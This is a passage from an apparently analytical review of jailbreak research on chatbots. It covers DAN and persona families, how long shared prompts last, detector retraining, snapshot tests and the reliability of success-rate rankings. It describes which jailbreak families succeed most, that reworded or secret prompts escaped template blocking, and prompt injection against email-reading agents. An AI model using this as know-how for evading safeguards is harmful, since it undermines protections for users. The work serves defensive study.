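| By 2025 | Giarrusso and colleagues' classroom contest | Impersonation and fiction | Conversations |
| Late 2025 | Gray Swan's contest against AI agents | Claiming a valid reason | Injection attempts |

The second row is the best evidence about what people typed into chatbots in this period. Jiang and colleagues list the eight most common themes among the techniques they extracted. Role play comes first, and two of the other seven, "fictional character" and "detailed character", also involve inventing a character. Another two, rule-breaking and the denial of ethical constraints, describe much of DAN's purpose. Coded language comes second, although few prompts in the hand-sorted forum collections relied on codes. The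 label may cover euphemisms as well as actual codes, or people may use coded language in private more than they post about it.

The sample from early 2025 comes from *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), which used programs to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub and Twitter for discussions of weaknesses in language models. The programs searched for keywords from a list that grew over time, then a language model judged whether each post was relevant. In five months they collected 198 items, which the researchers tested on nine commercial models.

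Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation is the "dominant threat vector" for current models. Their evidence is that psychological attacks succeeded more often than technical ones in these tests. An attack can succeed often and still be rare, so this doesn't show what most people were using in 2025. A simple count would also be distorted by how the system selected its material. On Reddit it favoured threads with many comments per upvote, and on GitHub and Twitter it followed security researchers as well as ordinary users.

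Their result is compatible with the older evidence because they use "psychological" very broadly. They describe role-play and narrative framing as psychological manipulation, in contrast to methods such as encoding or odd characters. Much of what Shen and colleagues found in 2023 would count as psychological under that description.

Some recent studies use much older prompts. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, from October 2025, takes its jailbreaks mainly from two collections made in 2023. The keyword counts fit that date, with "chatgpt" the most common at 237, "openai" at 107 and "dan" at 62. The study's large count of role-play prompts is therefore very weak evidence of what people were writing in 2025.

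*The Art of the Jailbreak* (May 2026) is a more extreme case. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues produced 114,000 prompts by combining 912 sets of strategies with 125 harmful requests, so each set appears exactly 125 times. This helps compare strategies under equal conditions, but the counts don't show how popular each strategy is.

The strategies also came from users only indirectly. Jiang and colleagues made the WildJailbreak dataset by combining the techniques from their 2023–24 chat logs with plain requests. Hossain and colleagues then used a language model to extract strategies again from 1,152 of its entries. A technique that users invented in 2025 couldn't have entered the collection this way. The study is therefore evidence that researchers in 2026 still relied on techniques from the first 18 months of ChatGPT, but not that users did.

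### What the lack of a single collection prevents

Suppose we want to know whether story-based prompts became more common. Their share of a pooled collection at time $t$ is

$$F(t) = \sum_k w_k(t)\, f_k(t)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the collection that comes from source $k$, and $f_k$ is the share of that source's prompts that are story-based. $F$ can rise because users change what they write, which changes $f_k$, or because the researchers draw on different sources, which changes $w_k$.

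The second effect can be large. To take invented numbers, suppose that stories always make up 5% of forum prompts and 40% of website prompts. If websites supply 20% of the collection, the overall share of stories is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.12$$

If websites later supply 80%, the share becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.33$$

Narrative prompts seem to have almost tripled, though nobody has changed their habits. The shift to FlowGPT in September 2023 could explain the increase.

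Following a single source would avoid the problem, but researchers mostly can't do that for 2023 to 2026 because the samples in the table come from different places. The subreddit r/ChatGPT is a partial exception, since both Shen and colleagues and Gasmi and colleagues took posts from it. But Shen and colleagues chose posts by their tags, while Gasmi and colleagues chose them by keywords and the amount of discussion. To compare the two years, researchers would have to select posts from the subreddit's archives by the same rule and label them with the same codebook.

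Until someone does this, we can't date the rise or decline of any family after 2023. We also can't tell whether a family that seems new in a 2025 sample was new or had been around for years in places where nobody was collecting prompts.

### Did personas decline?

Persona prompts seem to have remained prominent at least up to 2024, although the original DAN text is probably a relic of 2023. Role play leads Jiang and colleagues' list, and impersonation and fiction was the largest family in Giarrusso and colleagues' classroom contest.

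A persona can also seem to decline because of how researchers count. In a single-label scheme, the share of prompts that count as personas is

$$s = p\,q$$

where $p$ is the share of prompts that contain a persona, and $q$ is the share of those in which the coder considers the persona the main technique. Suppose 80% of the jailbreak prompts sent to the detective-novel chatbot contain a persona in each of two years. In the first year the persona is always the main technique, so the scheme reports 80%. In the second year, half of the prompts with a persona also translate the question, and the coder considers the translation more important. The scheme now reports 40%, although people are using personas exactly as often as before. A multi-label scheme would report 80% in both years.

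We would expect this if users absorbed personas into longer prompts, and Advanced shows that such prompts existed. Advanced appeared in February 2023, when DAN was still new, so users were developing short persona prompts and long combined ones at the same time. They didn't start with simple personas and move on to combinations once those failed.

Role-play jailbreaks may well have become less common since then. Claude was already refusing them in 2023, and most recent models refused the expert personas that Mustafa and colleagues tried in 2025. People have little reason to keep using a technique that fails. But users might have moved to fictional personas, some of which still worked.

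Users seem more likely to have combined personas with other techniques than to have stopped using personas. Leaving a persona in a prompt takes almost no effort, and people who copy templates tend to keep the parts they don't need. But for 2025 and 2026 this is mostly a guess. Coders could check it by recording every technique in each of a few hundred recent prompts.

### Did multi-turn and agent attacks increase?

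Multi-turn attacks, which work towards a forbidden answer over several messages, feature much more in recent research than in studies from 2023. But Inie and colleagues' interviews show that people were using them from the start.

The early collections left out multi-turn attacks, since Shen and colleagues gathered single prompts and Jiang and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations. Some researchers still exclude them, including Hossain and colleagues, who want to study the wording of a prompt separately from the conversation around it. That is a sensible reason, but it means that a 2026 dataset without multi-turn attacks is not evidence that they are rare.

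Multi-turn attacks may have become more common, or researchers may only have started to count them. A researcher could partly test this with WildChat, which contains whole conversations, by counting how many successful jailbreaks each month took one message and how many took several, though the count would stop in May 2024.

A real increase is much more likely for attacks on AI agents. Hiding instructions in an email works only against an assistant that reads email and has tools it can be made to misuse. Few people had such an assistant in 2023, but by late 2025 there were enough capable agents for Gray Swan to test 13 models.

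The size of the increase is less certain, because the large counts of agent attacks come from contests and grow when organisers hold more contests or offer bigger prizes. Most of these attacks are also prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so they can rise steeply without any change in how often ordinary users try to talk a chatbot out of a refusal.

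## How long does a shared prompt last?

Shen and colleagues found that large families of jailbreak prompts circulated for about seven months on average in 2023, but most of the prompts they tested rarely worked on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released that November. How long a prompt lasts therefore depends on whether we measure how long people keep posting it, how long it stays popular, or how long it works. People may keep posting a prompt for months after it stops working, and a prompt that still works may have very few users.

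### How long people keep posting a prompt

Shen and colleagues measured each family's span, the number of days from its first sighting to its last. It averaged 42 days for small families and 208 for large ones.

Part of this difference would appear even if every family circulated for the same length of time, because researchers have more chances to catch a family both early and late when it has many sightings. We can estimate the size of this effect with a null model, which shows what to expect if the families don't differ in how long they circulate.

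Suppose that the librarian prompt and the retired-detective prompt both circulate for a period $T$, and that researchers find $n$ copies of a prompt at random moments. The sightings cut the period into $n+1$ gaps, counting the one before the first sighting and the one after the last. Each gap has an average length of $T/(n+1)$. The span covers all but the two outer gaps, so

$$E[\text{span}] = T\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

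The expected span is a third of $T$ with two sightings and 39/41 of $T$, or 95%, with 40. If $T$ is 365 days, which is close to the length of the collection, these spans are 122 and 347 days. A prompt with 40 sightings would seem to last nearly three times as long as one with two, even though people were sharing both all year.

The real difference is larger, since 208 is about five times 42. Both averages also fall well below the model's predictions, so most families probably didn't circulate evenly for a whole year. To estimate how long they did circulate, we can turn the formula round:

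$$\hat{T} = \text{span} \times \frac{n+1}{n-1}$$

Small families had two accounts on average and large ones had 24. If each account counts as one sighting, small families circulated for about 126 days and large ones for about 226 days, or 1.8 times as long.

This estimate is sensitive to the number of sightings in a small family. With three sightings instead of two, the estimate for small families would fall to 84 days, and large families would have lasted 2.7 times as long as small ones. A family with a single sighting has a span of zero however long people shared it, which lowers the average for small families. Large families probably circulated for longer, but two or three times as long is more believable than five.

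Shen and colleagues stopped collecting on 25 December 2023 at the latest, so they also underestimate the span of any family that people were still sharing then. This problem, called right-censoring, most affects families that appeared late. The Exception family, first seen in mid-August, could have had a recorded span of at most 131 days. Its recorded span was 123 days, which is shorter than the Advanced family's 280 days but a larger share of the time available.

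We can also check whether a family had really disappeared by the end. Let $W$ be the time from its first sighting to the end of the collection, and $g$ the silence after its last sighting. If people were still sharing the family at a steady rate, the chance of a silence at least that long would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{g}{W}\right)^{n-1}$$

For Exception, with 32 accounts and eight days of silence, the chance of a silence that long if sharing had continued at the same rate is about 14%, so it is weak evidence that sharing had stopped. For Basic, the original DAN family, with 39 accounts and 75 days of silence, the chance is about one in 10,000. People copy one another, so the sightings aren't independent and the true chance is higher. Even so, people had very probably stopped sharing the original DAN text or were sharing it much less.

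A family's span also doesn't show how long any single copy stays online. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) offers a way to measure this for injections hidden in web pages. It started with pages that contained injections in October 2025, then checked archived copies from three, six and twelve months earlier to see whether the injection was already there. Researchers could do the same for pages that host jailbreak prompts, if archives still hold them. However, starting from pages that are still online overrepresents long-lived copies, because a copy deleted after a week is unlikely to be there on the day of the search. Following new posts from the day they appear would avoid this.

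### How long a prompt stays popular

Piet and colleagues studied popularity using the votes recorded in their 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, which date from 26 February to 27 December 2023. Some days had several copies and others had none, so they filled the gaps by assuming that votes changed at a steady rate between copies.

They used these votes to simulate which templates people chose each day. Half of the simulated users are novices, who choose templates by total votes, and half are experienced users, who choose by recent gains in votes.

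Suppose the site lists only two templates. The librarian has 900 votes and gains one a day, while the retired detective has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices choose the librarian 90% of the time and experienced users 10% of the time, so each template gets half of the day's draws.

The resulting usage data are modeled, because Piet and colleagues knew how people voted but not who copied a template or how often. Their chart of five well-known templates shows different ones leading at different points in the ten months, and the timing depends on their assumptions about novices and experienced users.

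Some of those assumptions affect lifespan directly. A template enters the simulation only on the day it received the most net votes, which the researchers treat as the day it went viral. They ignore its earlier votes, so the simulation leaves out any period when a small group was using it quietly. A template also keeps its votes unless people change them. Simulated novices therefore keep choosing an old favourite that real users may have abandoned, and its share shrinks only as other templates gain votes.

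Chat logs would give a more direct measure. WildChat records the time of each conversation, so researchers could count how many people used DAN or Narotica each week and see how long each prompt's count stayed above, say, half its peak. The results would still cover only one service, and only users who had agreed to have their conversations published.

### What a detector's mistakes reveal

Piet and colleagues also measured how quickly jailbreak prompts change by letting a detector go out of date. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

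Weekly retraining on its own labels removed most of this loss. The procedure was simple:

1. Train the detector on one month of prompts that people have labelled.
2. Use it to label the next week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts to the training data, treating the detector's labels as correct.
4. Retrain the detector and go back to step 2.

The researchers compared detectors that were each set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Over the whole period, a detector retrained on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as one retrained on correct labels. A detector with no retraining caught 95.8% over the whole period and 94.5% in the final month. Retraining once a month worked as well as retraining every week.

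The method depends on an accurate initial detector, because a self-trained detector learns from its own labels, including the wrong ones. When the researchers began with one week of labelled prompts instead of a month, the detector couldn't reach the setting at which only 0.1% of harmless prompts are flagged. At a looser setting, with 0.3% flagged, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks. This fell to 95.6% when it was retrained monthly, almost exactly what it achieved with no retraining.

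A detector trained on jailbreak prompts from early 2023 still recognised about 19 in 20 of those from the end of the year, and Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks change slowly. The result is limited evidence that jailbreak prompts have long lives, because the way the researchers built the data makes slow change likely. Most of their jailbreaks repeat one of 76 templates, and half of the simulated users choose templates by accumulated votes. If Shen and colleagues are right that the site added nothing after May, the simulated users had no new templates to choose from for the last seven months.

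The other jailbreaks in the dataset are real posts from JailbreakHub, which Piet and colleagues relabelled by hand, and these could change faster. Reporting their results separately would show how much of the stability comes from the simulation. When the researchers tested the self-trained detector on unfamiliar attacks, it missed most of the machine-generated prompts.

A detector's misses are also weak evidence of whether prompts still work. Of the jailbreaks the self-trained detector missed, 43% didn't produce a harmful reply from Mistral, the model Piet and colleagues used for testing. Some of those prompts may have been too weak, and others contained requests that weren't very harmful.

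### How long a prompt works

The best evidence on how long a shared prompt keeps working comes from model snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model that let researchers run the same prompt before and after an update. Shen and colleagues did this with three snapshots of GPT-3.5 from 2023. They tested 55 prompts from the 11 large families, five from each, and 129 from smaller families.

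| Snapshot | Baseline rate | Average ASR, large families | Best prompt, large families | Average ASR, smaller families | Best prompt, smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference, but the November one made most of the prompts nearly useless. The rate at which the model answered forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt barely changed. If OpenAI had mainly taught the model to refuse more of these questions, that rate should have fallen too.

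By November, the model answered 41.6% of the plain questions but only 10.3% of the same questions when they came with a prompt from a large family. Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, into the prompts that had stopped working, and the model refused to answer those too.

The new safeguard seems to have recognised the template and refused whatever came after it. Claude v1.3 had behaved much the same way with role-play templates. The tests don't show whether OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to do this or put a separate filter in front of it, and Shen and colleagues call it only an "undisclosed safeguard". The safeguard depended partly on wording, so some reworded prompts worked better than the originals.

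Blocking templates is a sensible response to prompts that thousands of people copy, and it makes famous prompts stop working sooner. Consistent with this, prompts from the large families did slightly better than the others in March and clearly worse in November. On the March snapshot, 87 of the 184 prompts had an ASR above 80%. On the November snapshot only three did, all from smaller families. Two of the three came from Discord, where users sometimes kept prompts secret. Secrecy may have protected these two, but three prompts are too few to tell.

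Testing three snapshots shows only roughly when a prompt stopped working. A prompt first posted on 8 January that worked in June but not in November lasted between 156 and 302 days. This range applies only to the snapshots that developers could choose for their own software. OpenAI may have changed the public ChatGPT website at other times.

Users' reports don't narrow the range much. Some people said DAN had stopped working within days of its first appearance in December 2022. They may have been right, but a model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next, so somebody who tries a prompt once could easily mistake a chance refusal for a fix. Shen and colleagues asked every question five times with each prompt, partly because of this variation.

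People also kept posting prompts that no longer worked on the newest version. Five of the 11 large families were still appearing after 6 November, perhaps because their users hadn't noticed the change or wanted the prompts for another model. So although the study found that one highly effective prompt had stayed online for more than 240 days, it may not have worked on ChatGPT for all that time. Its ASR was above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those tests used snapshots from March.

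In real conversations from WildChat, by contrast, Creo and colleagues found that chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way, while users' messages were about as toxic as before. They attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The drop had a Cliff's delta of −0.217, which they consider small but meaningful. No other month, including November, had a change that large.

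This seems to contradict the snapshot tests, where the June version made no difference and the November version made a large one, most likely because the two studies measured different things. Most toxic conversations probably contain no template, so a safeguard that blocks templates would hardly affect the overall toxicity of replies. An update that made the model less willing to write explicit text would lower overall toxicity but hardly affect templates. WildChat's operators may also have switched to the new versions after their release dates. Either way, we can't tell from an average over all conversations when any particular prompt stopped working.

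### Old prompts on newer models

Later tests suggest that older public attacks have become much less effective, though most of these tests used attacks written by researchers. *JailMeter* reran 11 published methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, counting an attempt as a success only if the reply fully answered the request. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single model family.

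Some jailbreaks failed for reasons unrelated to safety. Small models were sometimes harder to jailbreak than large ones because they couldn't follow long, complicated instructions. Some methods also change the request so much that the model answers a different question. An old prompt may therefore fail on a weak model that has hardly any safeguards, and that failure shouldn't be counted as a fix.

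*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed, published templates almost never worked on those two models. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crime, still includes DAN among its jailbreaks more than three years after Walker posted it. The models it lists include GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, so researchers may retest old prompts without testing them on the models people currently use.

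Prompts can also fail while they are still new. When Gasmi and colleagues tested the prompts they had gathered from online communities in early 2025, 2.0% of attempts led to harmful content, 52.9% to a clear refusal and 44.9% to an ambiguous or partial reply. The rate of harmful replies ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

We can't compare that 2.0% with the 68.5% that prompts achieved on GPT-3.5 in early 2023. Gasmi and colleagues ran every item in 71 altered forms, including translations and encodings, and some of these changes may have broken prompts that originally worked. They also didn't require that an item had ever worked. But a rate this low suggests that many of the items people shared in 2025 never worked on these models.

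A prompt can also last longer on one model than on another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 jailbreak prompts on twelve models. On every model, 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten, and another 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten. The success of the remaining 89% depended on the model or on chance. A prompt that worked reliably on one model was more likely to work on another if both had the same base model.

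If models with the same training can differ in which prompts they resist, a prompt might stop working on a new version even though nobody tried to block it. This makes a single failure after an update harder to interpret. Chance can't explain the change in GPT-3.5 in November 2023, though, because too many prompts failed together and the model also refused harmless sums.

Running the 184 prompts from 2023 on today's models, with the same questions and a new baseline, would be a more direct test than any of these. It would show how many of the prompts still work and whether models still refuse harmless requests placed inside them.

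### From disclosure to fix

Security researchers normally tell a company about a weakness before they publish it. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT, and LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. They don't say when they contacted each company, so we can't measure how long any fix took or tell whether OpenAI's November safeguard was a response. OpenAI could also have found the prompts itself, since most of them were on public websites.

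Gasmi and colleagues planned to notify a company within 48 hours of finding a critical weakness and then wait 90 days before publishing it. A weakness counted as critical if it scored at least 80 out of 100 on their risk scale. The highest score in their collection was 47, so no prompt qualified for disclosure, and the study couldn't measure how quickly companies respond.

Piet and colleagues say that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. They give this as background and don't measure it. Such a delay is plausible for fixes that require retraining the model, but a company can update a separate detector much sooner, and the weekly retraining by Piet and colleagues shows how that could work. How quickly a company fixes the problem may therefore depend more on which safeguard it changes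 than on how serious the prompt is.

To measure the interval properly, we would need the dates when a company received a report and deployed a fix, and tests of the prompt before and after the fix. Companies that pay people to report jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, presumably have both dates. The tests should also include close variants of the prompt, because a fix that stops one exact text within a day might be less useful than a slower one that stops the variants as well.

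### What a true survival curve would need

A survival curve would show the share of prompts that still work a given number of days after somebody first posted them. The usual way to estimate one is the Kaplan–Meier method:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \leq t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of prompts still working and under observation just before age $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number of those that stopped working at that age. The method also uses prompts that researchers could follow for only part of the time.

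Suppose that we follow ten prompts for the detective-novel chatbot, all of which work when their authors post them. Two have stopped working at 30 days, so the estimate is 0.80. Two of the other eight are only 60 days old when our study ends, so we never see them at 90 days. Of the six that do reach 90 days, three have stopped working, and the estimate becomes

$$0.80 \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{6}\right) = 0.40$$

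If we had counted the two young prompts as failures, we would have got 0.30, and if we had counted them as survivors, 0.50.

To measure how long real prompts last, researchers would first need to choose a sample on the day of posting, before anyone knows which prompts will become popular. Samples from archives and vote rankings leave out most of the prompts that disappeared early. Researchers would then test each prompt at fixed ages on the model the public was using at the time. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would be a good schedule, but their published results cover only the first round.

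Each test would need the same set of requests, several attempts at each, and a baseline rate from the same day. Without the baseline, old prompts would seem to work again if the model had simply become more willing to answer everything. The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as working. A margin over the baseline would be a better threshold than a fixed ASR, because a prompt with an ASR of 40% adds nothing if the model answers 41% of the requests without it.

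Testing at fixed ages gives only a range for each failure, so a prompt that worked at 30 days and failed at 90 could have stopped working at any point in between. A prompt might also fail on one version of a model and work again on the next, but the Kaplan–Meier method treats the first failure as final. If that happens often, reporting the share of prompts that work at each age would be simpler and more accurate. Researchers should also save the exact text of every prompt and the name of every model version, since a company may withdraw an old version before anyone repeats the test.

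## Which families succeed most often, and can the rankings be trusted?

Prompts that give a model a persona, or ask it to imitate another AI, rank at or near the top for success rate in most tests that compare families. Their lead is often small, though, and the choice of model, requests and scoring rule can affect the results more than the prompt family does.

### The largest test of shared prompts

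Shen and colleagues tested their 11 large families on six models from 2023. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and checked the questions for relevance. From each family they took the earliest prompt, the latest, the most central and two chosen at random. They sent every question with every prompt five times, so each model received

$$13 \times 30 \times 5 \times 11 \times 5 = 107{,}250$$

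queries. They single out two families for the strength of their best prompts: Advanced, which combines a supposed developer mode with other techniques, and Toxic, which demands profanity.

| Model | Baseline rate | Average ASR, 55 prompts | Best Advanced prompt | Best Toxic prompt | Best prompt of any family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
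| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 86.4% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

One of these two families had the best prompt on four of the six models. On GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM, some other family apparently did. But a family's best prompt doesn't reliably indicate how well its other prompts work. On PaLM 2, the best prompt reached 91.0%, while the average prompt added less than three percentage points to the baseline rate.

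The results on GPT-3.5 were just as uneven. Of the 55 prompts, 37 had an ASR above 80%. Since the overall average was 68.5%, the other 18 can't have averaged more than about 33%, which is below the baseline rate. As a group, these 18, a third of the prompts from the most popular families, made the model answer less often than it did with no jailbreak prompt.

Prompts from large families succeeded more often, and the averages understate the difference. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from smaller families, and their average ASR was 64.4%, only four points below that of large families. However, 39% of these prompts had an ASR above 80%, compared with 67% of those from large families. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people spread the prompts that work.

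A filter can also change which prompts look strong. When Shen and colleagues passed GPT-3.5's replies through OpenAI's moderation tool, the average attack success rate fell from 68.5% to 59.4%. The prompt that had done best without the filter fell from 99.4% to 56.3%, slightly below that average.

### Why five prompts per family are too few

For ranking families, the number of prompts matters far more than the number of queries, which exceeded 100,000. Asking 1,950 questions with the same prompt gives a precise estimate of that prompt's success rate but no information about other prompts in its family.

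Suppose we test $k$ prompts from a family with $n$ queries each. Let $\sigma_p$ be the spread in true success rates between prompts, and $\sigma_q$ the spread between individual queries with one prompt. If we draw the prompts at random and treat the queries as independent, the standard error of the family's average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{kn}}$$

The counts above imply a standard deviation of at least 25 points across the 55 prompts. We don't know how much of this spread lies within families, but 25 points is a reasonable figure for illustration. The value of $\sigma_q$ can't exceed 50 points. With $k = 5$ and $n = 1{,}950$,

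$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{25^2}{5} + \frac{50^2}{9{,}750}} \approx 11.2$$

Almost all of this comes from the first term, so even an unlimited number of queries would leave a standard error of about 11.2 points. Two families would have to differ by about 31 points before we could be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't due to chance in which prompts the researchers picked. Detecting a difference of 10 points by the same standard would require about 48 prompts per family, and some families don't have that many.

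The rankings are somewhat more reliable if we only want to describe the texts in the collection. Testing five prompts from a family of nine covers more than half of the family, which cuts the standard error by about 30%. But people usually want rankings to answer broader questions, such as whether persona prompts are more dangerous than prompts with false guidelines. For those questions, the prompts in JailbreakHub are themselves a sample, so this reduction doesn't apply.

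Copied prompts reduce the effective sample size further. Yu and colleagues changed a very effective persona prompt one component at a time and found that renaming the model's character hardly mattered, but removing other parts of the persona made the prompt much less effective. Testing five versions of DAN that differ only in the character's name is therefore closer to testing one persona prompt than five.

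### Subtracting the baseline rate

The average ASR also depends heavily on what the researchers ask. These are Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, in order of how much the jailbreak prompts added:

| Topic | Baseline rate | Average ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | +62.5 |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | +55.3 |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | +49.0 |
| Privacy violations | 13.3% | 60.0% | +46.7 |
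| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | +46.4 |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | +45.4 |
| Government decisions | 34.7% | 70.6% | +35.9 |
| Economic harm | 54.7% | 75.0% | +20.3 |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | +7.1 |
| Health consultation | 60.0% | 61.6% | +1.6 |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | −0.1 |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | −5.4 |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | −7.1 |

Illegal activity has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in the table and political lobbying has the highest, but of the two, jailbreak prompts raised the rate only for illegal activity. Some prompts lowered it for lobbying. One of these, from the Exception family, gave the model such a narrow sexual role that it declined to write campaign emails.

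The models answered most questions about political lobbying, legal opinion and pornography even without jailbreak prompts, so the high ASR on these topics isn't evidence that jailbreaking worked. Shen and colleagues call them the three most vulnerable topics, in that order. Averaged over the six models, the ASR for lobbying was 93.0% without jailbreak prompts and 85.5% with them. For both legal opinion and pornography, it was about half a percentage point lower with the prompts.

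Subtraction has its own weakness, because it gives only the net effect. If $B$ is the baseline rate, $r$ the share of refusals that a prompt turns into answers, and $l$ the share of answers that it turns into refusals, then

$$\text{ASR} = B(1-l) + (1-B)\,r$$

For health questions, the net change was 1.6 points. The prompts may have done almost nothing, or they may have overturned half of the refusals and caused new refusals on 31% of the questions that the model would otherwise have answered. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare the replies to each question with and without a jailbreak prompt.

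When every family faces the same questions on the same model, subtracting the baseline doesn't change their order, because it takes the same amount from each. But the mix of topics can change the order. A family that works well on fraud but interferes with campaign emails loses points in Shen and colleagues' average, although someone trying to commit fraud wouldn't care about the emails.

### A human-scored ranking

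Yu and colleagues compared broader families by combining their 448 prompts with a sample of 161 harmful requests and running each combination five times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Two people rated each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed response), and a third settled disagreements.

They report two measures. One is a success rate that counts every reply scoring above 0. The other, expected maximum harmfulness, takes the highest of the five scores for each request and averages these over the requests $Q$:

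$$\text{EMH} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_i s_q^i$$

where $s_q^i$ is the score of the $i$-th reply to request $q$.

| Family | Prompts | Success rate, all requests | Misinformation | Explicit content | Malware | EMH, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | 29% | 40% | 16% | 31% | 0.95 |
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | 27% | 38% | 14% | 33% | 0.91 |
| Role play | 141 | 24% | 35% | 12% | 30% | 0.83 |
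| Disguised intent | 10 | 21% | 39% | 4% | 27% | 0.71 |
| Structured response | 42 | 20% | 31% | 12% | 26% | 0.70 |

Both measures rank the families in the same order, which is mildly reassuring. But only nine points separate the top family from the bottom one, and the order changes with the type of request. Disguised intent ranks second for misinformation and far behind the others for explicit content, and its rates are based on only ten prompts. Hybrid strategies' lead over virtual AI simulation is too small to matter, and it disappears for malware requests.

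Prompts within the same family vary in effectiveness here too, and a random prompt from even the best family is likely to be weak. Only four of the 448 prompts averaged a success rate above 50% and an EMH above 1 across the three models. Two were hybrids, one was a virtual AI simulation and one was a role-play prompt.

Yu and colleagues' success rates are much lower than Shen and colleagues', even though only Yu and colleagues counted vague replies as successes. On the three models that both teams tested, Shen and colleagues' average ASR was about 50% for requests labelled hate speech and 58% for those labelled malware. In Yu and colleagues' study, no family exceeded 27% for hate speech or 33% for malware. The teams used different prompts, questions and judges, and perhaps different versions of the models, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The gap between the studies is much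 larger than the gap between Yu and colleagues' best and worst families.

Even the ranking of models differs between studies. Shen and colleagues found the same average attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 clearly more resistant.

Liu and colleagues' ranking of ten patterns is even weaker evidence, because the top pattern's rank is based on two prompts. Most of their prompts also combine patterns, so a pattern's success may be due to the others it usually appears with.

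### Do longer prompts work better?

The same two studies seem to disagree about whether longer prompts succeed more often. Shen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.156 between a prompt's length and its ASR, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.257$). Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.264 between length and success rate ($p < 0.001$) and concluded that longer prompts could help.

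These results are compatible. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, so the approximate 95% range around their correlation runs from −0.11 to 0.41, which includes Yu and colleagues' value. Shen and colleagues' test was too small to rule out a modest effect of length.

Yu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prompt length and success, and it doesn't show that adding words makes a prompt work. Their virtual AI simulations average 434 tokens, while their disguised-intent prompts average 47, so longer prompts may do better partly because they belong to different families. Comparing long and short prompts within each family would help separate the effect of length from that of technique.

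### What counts as a success?

Shen and colleagues collected too many replies to read them all, so they used ChatGLM, one of the six models they tested, to judge whether each reply answered the question. On 400 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, ChatGLM was right 60.5% of the time without examples and 89.8% of the time with 15 labelled examples.

The judge's errors may not fall evenly across replies. Its accuracy (89.8%), precision (90.9%) and recall (92.4%) imply that it passed about 14% of the replies it should have failed. It can't have made this mistake so often on plain refusals, since the baseline rate for fraud on GPT-3.5 was only 0.7%. The errors must have been more common on other replies, probably cooperative ones that never gave a real answer. If jailbreak prompts produce more of those replies than bare questions do, the judge's errors inflated the prompts' measured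 effect.

Souly and colleagues criticised this kind of scoring more broadly in *StrongREJECT* (2024). As Maple and colleagues summarise it, a simple count of successes can overstate an attack's effectiveness when the model doesn't refuse but gives little useful harmful information. StrongREJECT therefore scores how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether the model refused.

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose we test two families on the detective-novel chatbot, with ten attempts each:

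| Family | Refuses | Chats cheerfully but names nobody | Names the murderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Translation | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The ranking depends on what counts as a success. If anything other than a refusal counts, the persona family succeeds 80% of the time and the translation family 50%. If the chatbot has to name the murderer, the persona family's rate drops to 20%, which puts it behind the translation family, still at 50%.

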